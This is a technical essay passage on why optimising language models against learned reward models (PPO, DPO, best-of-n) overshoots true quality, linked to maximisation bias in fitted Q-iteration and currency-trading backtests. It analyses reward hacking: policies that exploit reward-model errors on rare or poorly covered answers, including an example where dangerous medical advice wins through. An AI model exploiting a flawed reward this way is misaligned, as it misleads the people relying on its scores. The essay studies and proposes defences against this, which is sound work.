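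Actual training may stop well short of that solution. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO sample answers from the current policy and make those with above-average scores more likely, so the policy changes little when the scores are nearly equal. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes it ten times longer.

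A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the likely ones. Razin and colleagues prove that training against such a model can be arbitrarily slow. Training can be much faster with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided it scores one good answer far above the rest. For best-of-n, by contrast, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

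They also showed this in an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. One test reward model was this true reward with its scores squeezed together and their order preserved. The others ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs from the initial policy correctly. Over six passes through the training prompts, the true reward rose much more slowly with the squeezed model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the less accurate models worked better than training on the true reward itself.

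These results rule out treating policy-gradient training as a maximum, but they concern the speed of training. In the Gaussian model, halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the policy moves less far but its true gain at a given distance stays the same. The experiment fits this, since policies trained with more accurate reward models usually had a lower KL divergence at the same true reward. The selection view can therefore still explain a policy's true gain at a given distance, but not how long the policy takes to reach that distance.

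### A shortfall but never a fall

In the Gaussian model, more optimisation always raises true reward, though by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues note that if regressional Goodhart were the only effect, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy reward, but they observed it falling. They link regressional Goodhart to $\alpha$, the linear part of their curves, which leaves the downward bend unexplained.

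A formula in Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, makes it clear what a fall requires. It uses the factor $n u^{n-1}$ from the KL calculation for best-of-n, where $u$ is the share of answers that score lower than a given one. If $Q(u)$ is the average true reward at that rank, the expected true reward under best-of-n is

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The weight $n u^{n-1}$ shifts towards the highest scores as $n$ grows. With 64 samples, nearly half of it is on the top 1% of scores. $V_n$ can therefore fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere, meaning that over some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are worse on average. Gui and colleagues prove that this never happens when the error is normal and independent of the true reward, whatever the distribution of true rewards within a bounded range. Explaining the fall therefore requires dropping either the assumption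 that the error is normal or the assumption that it is independent of the true reward.

(Khalaf and colleagues state that true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That holds only if $Q$ itself turns at most once. If most of the top 10% of answers are bad but the top 0.01% are good, true reward can rise, fall and rise again, as it did for the question about what is full of holes but holds water.)

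### Error with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from a very large error on an ordinary answer.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty gives no protection when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A policy that gives 1% of its probability to answers with errors above 1,000 raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.15. Giving 0.001% to answers with errors above a million also raises the score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The true reward does not change in either case, because the policy selects on error alone. If errors were normal with standard deviation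 1, raising the average error by 10 would take a KL divergence of 50.

Best-of-n behaves similarly. Gui and colleagues compare three kinds of independent error when true reward is bounded. With normal errors, true reward rises towards the best possible value as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off below that value. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the reference policy's average, so if best-of-n beats random choice at some n, true reward peaks and then falls. In simulations with up to 512 samples, the heaviest-tailed errors all produced a clear fall. Errors from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom did not, although in theory true reward must fall at some larger n.

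Independent heavy-tailed error is a weak explanation of what Gao and colleagues saw. It can bring true reward back to its starting level but not push it lower, whereas their fitted curves continue below that level. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined also don't appear to have heavy tails. Scores from the Starling 7B reward model on 16,000 answers by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, although its scores on random text were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. They accept that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails, but think it more likely that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiment depended on the quality of the answer.

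### Error that depends on the answer

If the size of the error varies with quality, even normally distributed errors can cause the quality of the selected answer to fall. A normal error with a standard deviation of 2 exceeds 6 as often as one with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 3. With enough samples, the highest score therefore comes from the kind of answer whose errors have the largest spread.

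Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for questions with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-n first improves and then fails, with accuracy tending to zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

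$$\log n^\star = \frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

With a lead of 1 in the means and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the formula gives about 7 answers of each kind. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25, it gives about 3,000. The formula is approximate because $\sqrt{2\log n}$ overstates the expected maximum at realistic sample sizes. In the first case, the two expected maxima meet at about 30 answers of each kind, not 7.

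Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for graded rewards. As $n$ grows, the chosen answer's true reward approaches the level at which errors vary most. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than picking at random. This happened in their simulations, where true rewards ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 and the largest fall from the peak was 1.94. One failing reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

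It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is standard normal. The score is exact for answers whose true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a normal error with standard deviation 2 for answers inside it. As the required score rises, nearly all the answers that reach it come from inside the range, so true reward stops growing. (They give its limit as 0, which looks like a slip. Answers near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score, so the limit is 1.)

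Defenders of the selection view can fairly say that this repair is part of their view, because equal errors were a simplification and the optimiser's curse doesn't depend on them. In the currency example, the trader's choice also favoured the currencies with the noisiest records, and the trader was less likely to choose the best currency if its record was accurate.

Measurements on real reward models are harder to reconcile with this view. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were better than average. The other six combinations were all on a programming task. With one of these six reward models, accuracy rose up to two samples and then fell by 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the second sample onwards, by between 7.6 and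 17.1 points at 32 samples.

Unequal noise can't explain why accuracy falls when a second sample is added. Yano and colleagues show that accuracy on a problem falls between one and two samples only if wrong answers beat right ones in more than half of direct comparisons. Symmetric noise around a correct ranking never causes this, however unequal the noise is. These three reward models consistently scored wrong programs above right ones.

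Gui and colleagues also tested four reward models on a set of mathematics problems, with 256 answers to each. When given both question and answer, no model showed a statistically clear fall in performance as the number of samples grew. When given only the answer, one model peaked at four samples and lost about six points by 256. The fall was no longer clear when they used the usual chat format and masked the question, so the unfamiliar format may have contributed more than the missing question. The noise model takes the size of each error as given, so it doesn't explain why a change of format would make the errors worse.

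### Corrections that assume noise

If selection on noise were the whole problem, statistical corrections for it should also work for reward models. The corrections available for policies learned from data include splitting the data, resampling it and adjusting estimates for selection. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* points out that these correct only the forecast of a policy's performance and leave a bad policy unchanged. Its own method changes the policy by trading off the estimated improvement against the chance that the improvement will pass a significance test on separate data. The policy most likely to pass stays close to the one that produced the data and offers a small improvement with high confidence, much as a policy under a strong KL penalty would.

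*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* argues that the corrections to the forecast share the assumption that the estimates are right on average before anyone selects among them. An analyst can remove errors due to chance by choosing a policy with one model and evaluating it with a second model fitted to separate data. But if both models are too simple in the same way, or both pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce, they can share an error that the policy exploits. In a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, built so that no assignment could beat a random one, a standard evaluation reported employment gains of about 60%. Published studies of the same problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

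The same procedure would test the selection view on language models. In the Gaussian model with both variances equal to 1, the best of 16 answers scores 2.50 on average on the reward model that chose it. A second reward model with independent errors would score that answer 1.25 on average, which matches its average true reward. If the second model also scored the chosen answers higher than people do, the excess would be error that the two models share, and averaging out noise would not remove it.

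## The view that both problems come from gaps in the data

Theorists of offline reinforcement learning, which studies learning from fixed logs, mostly attribute FQI's failures on such logs to extrapolation error, the unrealistic values FQI gives to actions missing from the log. They explain reward-model overoptimisation in the same way. A reward model learns from the reference policy's answers, so it scores typical answers accurately. Optimisation then moves the language model towards answers that are rare in the reward model's training data, and favours those the reward model overrates. On this view, random noise matters less than these gaps in the data.

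Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting. They argue that if the labelled data leave out some answers, a developer can't find out what those answers are worth without asking someone to judge them. As support, they cite that collecting new feedback during training reduces overoptimisation. They conclude that the usual methods' poor use of the existing labels is mostly to blame, rather than a lack of information in those labels.

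### Coverage for answers

The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ on a prompt $x$ is

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The ratio is $\pi$'s probability of giving an answer divided by the reference policy's. The coefficient averages this ratio over $\pi$'s own answers, and a high coefficient means poor coverage. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy, 2 for a policy that gives only the better half of the reference policy's answers, and $1/p$ for a policy that always gives a single answer to which the reference policy assigns probability $p$.

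Let $\Delta(y)$ be the reward model's error on an answer, and $\varepsilon$ its root-mean-square error on answers from the reference policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the average error on the new policy's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|\Delta| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|\Delta|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta^2\big]} = \varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$$

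A small error on held-out answers is reassuring only if the coefficient is small too.

Suppose the true rewards of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores all but one of the answers exactly right. The exception turns up once in 10,000 samples and has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 2. The reward model has a root-mean-square error of only 0.02 and ranks 99.98% of pairs correctly. Best-of-n sampling gives the following averages.

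| Samples $n$ | Chance of drawing the rare answer | Score of the chosen answer | Its true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |

True reward peaks at about 100 samples and then collapses, while the score keeps rising. A policy that always gave the rare answer would have a coverage coefficient of 10,000, and the inequality would allow an average error of $0.02 \times 100 = 2$, which equals the actual error.

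Someone who labelled 5,000 pairs of the reference policy's answers would have a 37% chance of never seeing the rare answer. If they instead labelled answers selected by best-of-10,000, they would probably see it on the first or second try. Coverage theorists therefore care more about which answers people label than about how many.

### An accurate model and an empty promise

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* gives an example without noise in which a planner has good data by the usual standards, expects 95% of the best outcome, and gets nothing. The true outcome rises linearly from zero at treatment level 0 to its best value at level $t_0$, then falls linearly to zero at level 1. The planner fits a line through the origin.

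Let the best outcome be 1 and $t_0$ be 0.99. The fitted line has a slope of 0.995, and its mean squared error is only 0.0033. The line is highest at level 1, where it predicts 0.995 but the true value is 0. This happens even though the outcomes contain no noise and the planner has unlimited data. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves give the same line.

The coverage inequality does indicate the risk of overestimation. Levels above 0.99 make up 1% of the data, so a policy that picks among them at random has a coefficient of 100. The inequality then allows an average error of up to 0.58, and the actual overestimate is 0.49.

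But I wouldn't call this purely a gap in the data, because the planner also has unlimited records above 0.99. A more flexible curve would follow the drop, but a straight line can't, and the best line overall fits the other 99% well. The failure requires both a thinly covered region and a model too rigid to fit it, which statisticians call a misspecified model.

The paper accepts that such a sudden drop is unlikely with a single treatment level, but argues that models with many inputs leave much more room for one. Reward models have a great many inputs. The paper also surveys 55 papers that *Management Science* published between 2015 and 2024, each reporting the benefit of a policy learned from data. All but two measured that benefit with a fitted model's own predictions, and 25 defended this by citing the model's accuracy. Measuring a language model's progress by its reward-model score has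 the same weakness.

### Unlimited data from the wrong policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this combination of misspecification and shifting data to preference training. With unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's answers, the reward model converges to the best fit it can achieve on those answers. After the first training step, the policy gives somewhat different answers, which different reward-model parameters would usually fit better. Policy updates based on the reward model are then wrong in a way that more of the same data doesn't correct, and training may never reach the best policy.

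The argument works only if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. If it could, one set of parameters would be right for every policy, and training on unlimited data would recover those parameters as long as the reference policy gave every answer some probability.

Their remedy needs no new labels. They refit the reward model on the old comparisons, multiplying the loss on each pair by

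$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

A pair counts for more if the current policy is more likely to produce it. Van der Laan and Kallus reweight the records in FQI for the same reason. Refitting after every update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues train the policy for longer between refits. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, their method did better than standard PPO training and DPO.

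The weights can become very uneven, and an answer that nobody labelled gets no weight. If both answers in a pair are ten times as likely under the current policy as under the one that produced the data, the pair gets a weight of 100. The bound on the refitted model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a weight of 100 takes 10,000 times as much data.

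Ackermann and colleagues also say that a corrected reward model needn't lead to the best policy, and the planner's example shows why. Refitting the line only on levels above 0.99 would halve its prediction at level 1 to about 0.5, a fair forecast for a policy that picks among those levels. But any rising line is highest at level 1, so the planner would still choose that level.

### Why too many samples hurt

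For best-of-n, the coverage coefficient follows from the factor $n u^{n-1}$ by which the method reweights answers of rank $u$:

$$C = \int_0^1 \big(n u^{n-1}\big)^2\, du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1} \approx \frac n2$$

The reward model's average error on the chosen answers can therefore grow with the square root of $n$. In the example with the rare answer, the limit at 10,000 samples is 1.41, and the reward model overrates the chosen answers by 1.26.

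Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a guarantee. They compare best-of-n with any target policy whose coverage coefficient is $C$. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the rewards, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most about

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term is the risk that none of the $n$ samples is as good as the target's answers, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The second is the harm from errors in the reward model, which increases with $n$. The shortfall is smallest at $n \approx (C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, where it is about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$.

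They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, however many samples it uses. Best-of-n doesn't generally reach this limit. If the reward model's error falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by the same factor, but the guaranteed shortfall for best-of-n falls only by a factor of 100. They show with specific examples that this weakness belongs to best-of-n itself and doesn't come from a loose proof. It arises because a large $n$ helps find better answers, but keeping $n$ small is the only protection against rare, overrated ones.

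Best-of-n does reach the limit, apart from a logarithm, when no answer's ratio of target probability to reference probability is much higher than the average ratio. This holds for questions with right and wrong answers if the target picks among correct answers in the same proportions as the reference policy, because every correct answer then has the same ratio.

### A penalty on the ratio itself

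The remedy from the best-of-n paper, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)^2\right] = \frac{C^\pi - 1}{2}$$

Penalising this divergence is the same as penalising the coverage coefficient, which limits the reward model's error. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it penalises rare answers much less. An answer that the policy makes 1,000 times as likely enters the KL average as 6.9 and the coverage coefficient as 1,000.

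The best policy under a χ² penalty of strength $\beta$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers that score below $\lambda$ disappear, and the others gain in proportion to how far they exceed it. Under a KL penalty the gain is exponential. If scores range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a KL penalty lets the policy make one answer up to 22,000 times as likely as another, relative to the reference policy. A χ² penalty never lets it make an answer more than about 11 times as likely as before.

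Inference-time pessimism needs no training. It draws $n$ answers, uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$, then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its factor in the formula. With a suitable $\beta$, its shortfall is about $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, the best any method can guarantee. For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee still holds however large $n$ becomes. But the best $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which a developer usually doesn't know.

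Applying the three methods to the example with the rare answer, each at its best setting, gives:

| Method | Probability of the rare answer | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty, $\beta \approx 0.22$ | 4% | 0.76 |
| χ² penalty, $\beta \approx 0.006$ | 2% | 0.95 |
| Best-of-n, $n \approx 100$ | 1% | 0.98 |

The χ² penalty does much better than the KL penalty, but tuned best-of-n does better still. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so its result doesn't depend on how much the reward model overrates the rare answer. If the rare answer's score were 1.01 instead of 2, the KL penalty would reach 0.97 and the χ² penalty 0.98, while the best-of-n result would stay the same.

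Huang and colleagues tested both sampling methods with four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics and on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. With the small language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples, pessimism had the higher average in eight of twelve combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The benefit was clearest with the weakest reward model. On school mathematics, best-of-n with that model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%.

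This comparison favours pessimism, because $\beta$ was tuned while $n$ was fixed at 8,192. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, observe that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ mostly did at least as well as pessimism, in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. All the tasks also had right and wrong answers, and the theory predicts little difference between the two methods on such tasks.

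### Pessimism during training

The 2024 paper on KL regularisation builds the same penalty into DPO. Its method, χ² preference optimisation (χPO), changes DPO's loss only by replacing the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the ratio plus its logarithm. The number of comparisons χPO needs to match a given policy depends on that policy's coverage coefficient, whereas the number DPO needs depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent. For a language model, that coefficient is extremely large.

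An example with four answers shows the difference. The reference policy gives a safe answer half the time. Two rare answers each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and a bad answer has the remaining probability. The safe answer is worth 0.5. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but the developer doesn't know which is which. With 100 comparisons, the chance that neither rare answer appears in the data is about 13%. The labels then fit both possibilities equally well, and the reward model may learn the wrong one.

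If it does and $\beta$ is 0.1, DPO's policy gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time. The safe answer falls from 50% to 40%, although labellers prefer it to the bad one about 62% of the time. This may help explain why DPO sometimes makes preferred answers less likely during training. With the same mistaken reward and the same $\beta$, χPO gives the worthless answer 3% of the time and the safe one 93%. When $\beta$ is tuned, DPO's policy gives the safe answer at most 83% of the time, compared with 96% for χPO.

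χPO's guarantee has limits. Its bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that the labelled answers came from the reference policy. Developers often use answers from other models, and then a penalty on distance from the reference policy no longer measures distance from the data.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, address this case by training several policies on separate parts of the data and favouring answers to which all of them give a reasonable probability. Their training data, UltraFeedback, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while their method's win rate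 rose and levelled off. Their method's best win rates were 76% with a Llama model and 87% with a Mistral model, while χPO's were 71% and 83%. So far their proof covers only a finite table of prompts and answers, and a guarantee for general models with data from an unknown source remains an open problem.

Another approach lowers the reward itself where data are scarce. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the reward model's loss that reduces scores for answers a baseline policy seldom gives. With clean labels and no penalty on length, the method amounts to DPO plus a term that makes the baseline's answers more likely. But Huang and colleagues proved in 2024 that a loss of this form can fail in the four-answer example too. Guarantees for it need a convex set of policies, meaning one that contains every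 mixture of any two of its policies, and language models don't satisfy this condition.

Some theorists doubt that pessimism is worth the extra computation. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that simply following the estimated preferences can also be efficient, because the number of comparisons needed grows only as the inverse of the permitted shortfall. This approach avoids the demanding optimisation problems that many pessimistic methods solve at every step. Its guarantee still depends on how well the data cover the relevant policies, so the result challenges the need for pessimism more than the view that both problems come from gaps in the data.

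Poor coverage can hold back training even when the rewards are exactly right. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by how readily a policy produces a best answer. They construct a problem where the initial policy does so at least one time in six, and train the policy with REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO. The average reward rises throughout, but the probability of a best answer first becomes exponentially small, as the policy shifts to answers that are good but not best. Training then takes exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect policy doesn't prevent this collapse.

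They solve this by penalising distance from the most recent policy and moving that reference point as training goes on. This is safe when the rewards are exact, but with a learned reward it would presumably let the policy drift step by step away from the labelled answers, which the χ² penalty is meant to prevent.

### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block question the use of true reward to criticise best-of-n. Labellers say which of two answers is better, not by how much, so the size of a true reward may mean little. Sriraman and Block therefore judge a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against the reference policy, with ties counting half. They similarly measure the reward model's error as the share of pairs, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, on which it disagrees with the true ranking.

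Best-of-n makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as before, so errors in ranking can lower its true win rate by at most about $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. Its total shortfall against a target policy $\pi^*$ is roughly

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - n\right)_+\right]$$

leaving out logarithms. The second term counts the part of the target's probability that lies beyond $n$ times the reference policy's, which $n$ samples can't be expected to reproduce. Sriraman and Block prove that no method can guarantee much less than this at the best $n$. By this measure, tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier examples against it relied on rare answers with very high rewards, and such answers hardly affect a win rate.

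A large $n$ still does harm, and as a simple fix they propose drawing many answers and picking one at random from the top $1/M$ by score, so that more samples no longer push the choice towards the extreme. In the example with the rare answer, picking from the top seventieth gives an average true reward of 0.99, slightly better than best-of-n. They also prove that the χ² method can do arbitrarily worse than this one on win rate, although $M$ needs tuning just as $n$ did.

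Win rate can be the wrong measure when the worst answers are very bad. Suppose the rare answer gives dangerous medical advice, so its true reward is −100 instead of 0. Best-of-100 picks it 1% of the time. The average true reward falls from 0.98 to just below zero, but the win rate is still 98%, because a loss counts the same whether the answer is dull or dangerous.

### Errors on ordinary answers

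Rare answers can't explain every failure. Three of the reward models that Gui and colleagues tested on programming made accuracy worse even when choosing between only two samples. Best-of-two at most doubles the probability of any answer, and its coverage coefficient is only 4/3. The average error on the chosen programs can therefore exceed the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's programs by at most about 15%. Those reward models must have had large errors on programs that the language model often writes.

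Someone who blames gaps in the data could reply that the reward models may have been trained on few such programs, so the labelled data covered the reference policy's output poorly. If so, labelling ordinary programs from that policy would correct the scores, provided the labellers could tell which programs were right.

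## The view that preference data differ too much from trading records

Labelling more answers helps only if the labellers can tell good answers from bad ones. A trading log records money gained or lost, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement in this way. Someone could object on these grounds that the comparison between FQI and preference training is misleading. Currency trading is a good case for examining this difference, since researchers at the Politecnico di Milano have run FQI on real exchange rates in several studies.

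### A batch of exchange rates

In *Learning FX Trading Strategies with FQI and Persistent Actions*, Riva, Bisi and colleagues (2021) used minute-by-minute exchange rates between the US dollar and four other currencies. They trained models on prices from 2017 and 2018, used 2019 prices to choose among them, and tested the chosen models on 2020 prices.

The state contains the last 60 one-minute changes in the exchange rate, the time of day and the trader's current position. The action $a_t$ is the next position: long (1), which gains when the rate rises, short (−1), which gains when it falls, or flat (0). With $P_t$ for the price and $f$ for the fee, the reward is

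$$r_{t+1} = a_t\,(P_{t+1} - P_t) - f\,|a_t - a_{t-1}|$$

Positions are always worth $100,000, and the fee is $1 for each step between short, flat and long. Each trading day is a separate task, so there is no discounting.

Riva and colleagues also varied how long the trader must hold a position before choosing again. Shorter holding times give more chances to profit, but price changes over one minute contain more noise relative to any pattern. The returns in 2020, as percentages of the amount invested, were:

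| Traded against the US dollar | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euro | −1.45 | 6.91 | 1.65 |
| Pound | −11.30 | 14.29 | 6.43 |
| Euro or pound | −10.12 | 14.83 | 3.00 |
| Australian dollar | −15.14 | 3.63 | 8.83 |
| New Zealand dollar | −11.17 | 0.90 | −0.45 |
| Australian or New Zealand dollar | 8.42 | 10.09 | 6.80 |

Riva and colleagues blame noise for the poor results with a one-minute holding time. The regression trees for that holding time had almost twice as many nodes as the others, which suggests that they were fitting noise. Fees make trading on noise expensive. Forty-five position changes a day would cost 11.3% of the investment over about 250 trading days, even if the trades themselves broke even.

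This looks like the kind of failure that maximisation bias produces, but the results can't confirm it, because Riva and colleagues report what their policies earned, not what the fitted action values had predicted. They could easily have compared predicted with actual profit after one iteration, when a five-minute model predicts the profit over the next five minutes. The actual profit can be calculated from the 2020 prices.

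The number of iterations is also unclear. Riva and colleagues say they stopped at five, but six of the eighteen models in their results table come from iteration 6, 7 or 9. The one-minute model for the pound comes from iteration 1, so errors that build up over iterations probably contributed little to its loss.

Results from a single test year also depend heavily on luck. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, scaled to a year. Over one year, luck alone makes this ratio vary with a standard deviation of about 1. The eighteen Sharpe ratios in the table average 0.26 and have a standard deviation of 1.1, so I would not read much into any one of them. The pattern across holding times is more convincing, since all six five-minute models made money and five of the six one-minute models lost money. But the six models in each group aren't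 independent tests, because they trade overlapping currencies in the same year.

### Rewards for trades nobody made

Riva and colleagues assumed that their trades were too small to move the exchange rate, so the next price would have been the same whatever the trader did. This let them pair each minute's price change with every combination of three old and three new positions and compute the reward from the formula. Each minute gave them nine records, where a log of real trades would have given one. Bisi, Liotet and colleagues had already done this for the euro in *Foreign Exchange Trading* (2020).

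In the robot experiments, FQI-like methods failed because they overrated actions missing from the data. The trading data cover every action, so if the training years include a crash, they include the result of buying, selling and staying out at every minute of it. Only market conditions can be unfamiliar. All the models in the 2021 study had losses between March and May 2020, which Riva and colleagues link to the start of the pandemic.

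The nine records share one price change, however, so they contain no more information about prices than a single record does. Suppose that in some state the estimated average price change is $\hat m$, with standard error $s$. Ignoring fees, the three positions have estimated values of $\hat m$, 0 and $-\hat m$, and the largest of these is $|\hat m|$. If the true average change is zero and the error is normal, then

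$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\hat m|\big] = s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,s$$

The maximisation bias is 0.80 standard errors, even though the data cover every action perfectly. A fee reduces the bias because a small estimated gain is no longer enough to make trading look better than staying flat. For a trader who starts flat and pays a fee of one standard error, the bias falls to about 0.17. Small-scale currency trading therefore isolates the effect of noise unusually well, but it is of little use for studying the effect of actions missing from the data.

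Monaco, Riva and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Risk-Aversion and Size-dependent fees in FX Trading*, point out, however, that orders of around a million dollars cost more because it is hard to find someone to take the other side at once. They multiply the gap between buying and selling prices by a factor that grows with the order's size. If the analyst gets this factor wrong, every computed reward for a large trade is wrong in the same direction, and more price data won't correct the error. Bisi and colleagues call their own assumption of unlimited liquidity unrealistic.

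D'Eramo and colleagues tested the correction for maximisation bias on daily exchange rates between the pound and the dollar in an earlier paper, *Estimating Maximum Expected Value through Gaussian Approximation* (2016). They used Q-learning with a table of values instead of FQI. The state consisted of the recommendations of seven common trading indicators, such as moving averages, plus the previous action. They trained on data from September 1997 to January 2005 and tested on roughly the next three years.

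The plain maximum earned more than the double estimator in both periods. One version of the weighted estimator also used its weights to decide which actions to try during training. It earned the least in training but significantly more than the others in the test. D'Eramo and colleagues attribute this to greater exploration, which cost money at first but made its estimates more accurate. They say the double estimator did badly because in many states one action was much better than the rest, and the plain maximum has little bias in such states. The double estimator also gained and lost less than the others, so they infer in the supplement that it traded less often.

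I have some doubts about the explanation for the double estimator. Eight features with three values each give 6,561 possible states, but the training period has about 1,900 trading days, so many states must occur once or never. Q-learning went through the same days up to thirty times, and a given position earned the same profit on a given day each time. In a state that occurs once, a lucky price move would therefore look like a reliable advantage. D'Eramo and colleagues report only profits for this experiment, so we can't tell which estimator predicted profits best.

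### Choosing among backtests

A trader must also choose between strategies, usually by backtesting them, which means running each one on past prices. The best of many backtest results overstates, on average, how good that strategy is, for the same reason that the best of ten currencies looks better than it is.

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) simulated strategies with no skill over ten years of daily returns and measured each by the size of its average return in standard errors, ignoring the sign. The best of 100 strategies averaged 2.79 on the data used to choose it and 0.82 on new data. For the best of 1,000, the averages were 3.48 and 0.80. A single strategy without skill should average 0.80, so the search had found no skill. Searching through similar strategies inflates the best score less. When 500 strategies fell into ten groups of near-copies,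 the best averaged 1.90, the same as the best of ten independent strategies.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) complain in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that published results often leave out how many strategies the analyst tried. They also warn that if past price movements affect later ones, an overfitted strategy can be expected to lose money, not just earn nothing. Some papers do give the number of strategies tried. *VST* (2026) reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 portfolios and says that the selection inflates this figure.

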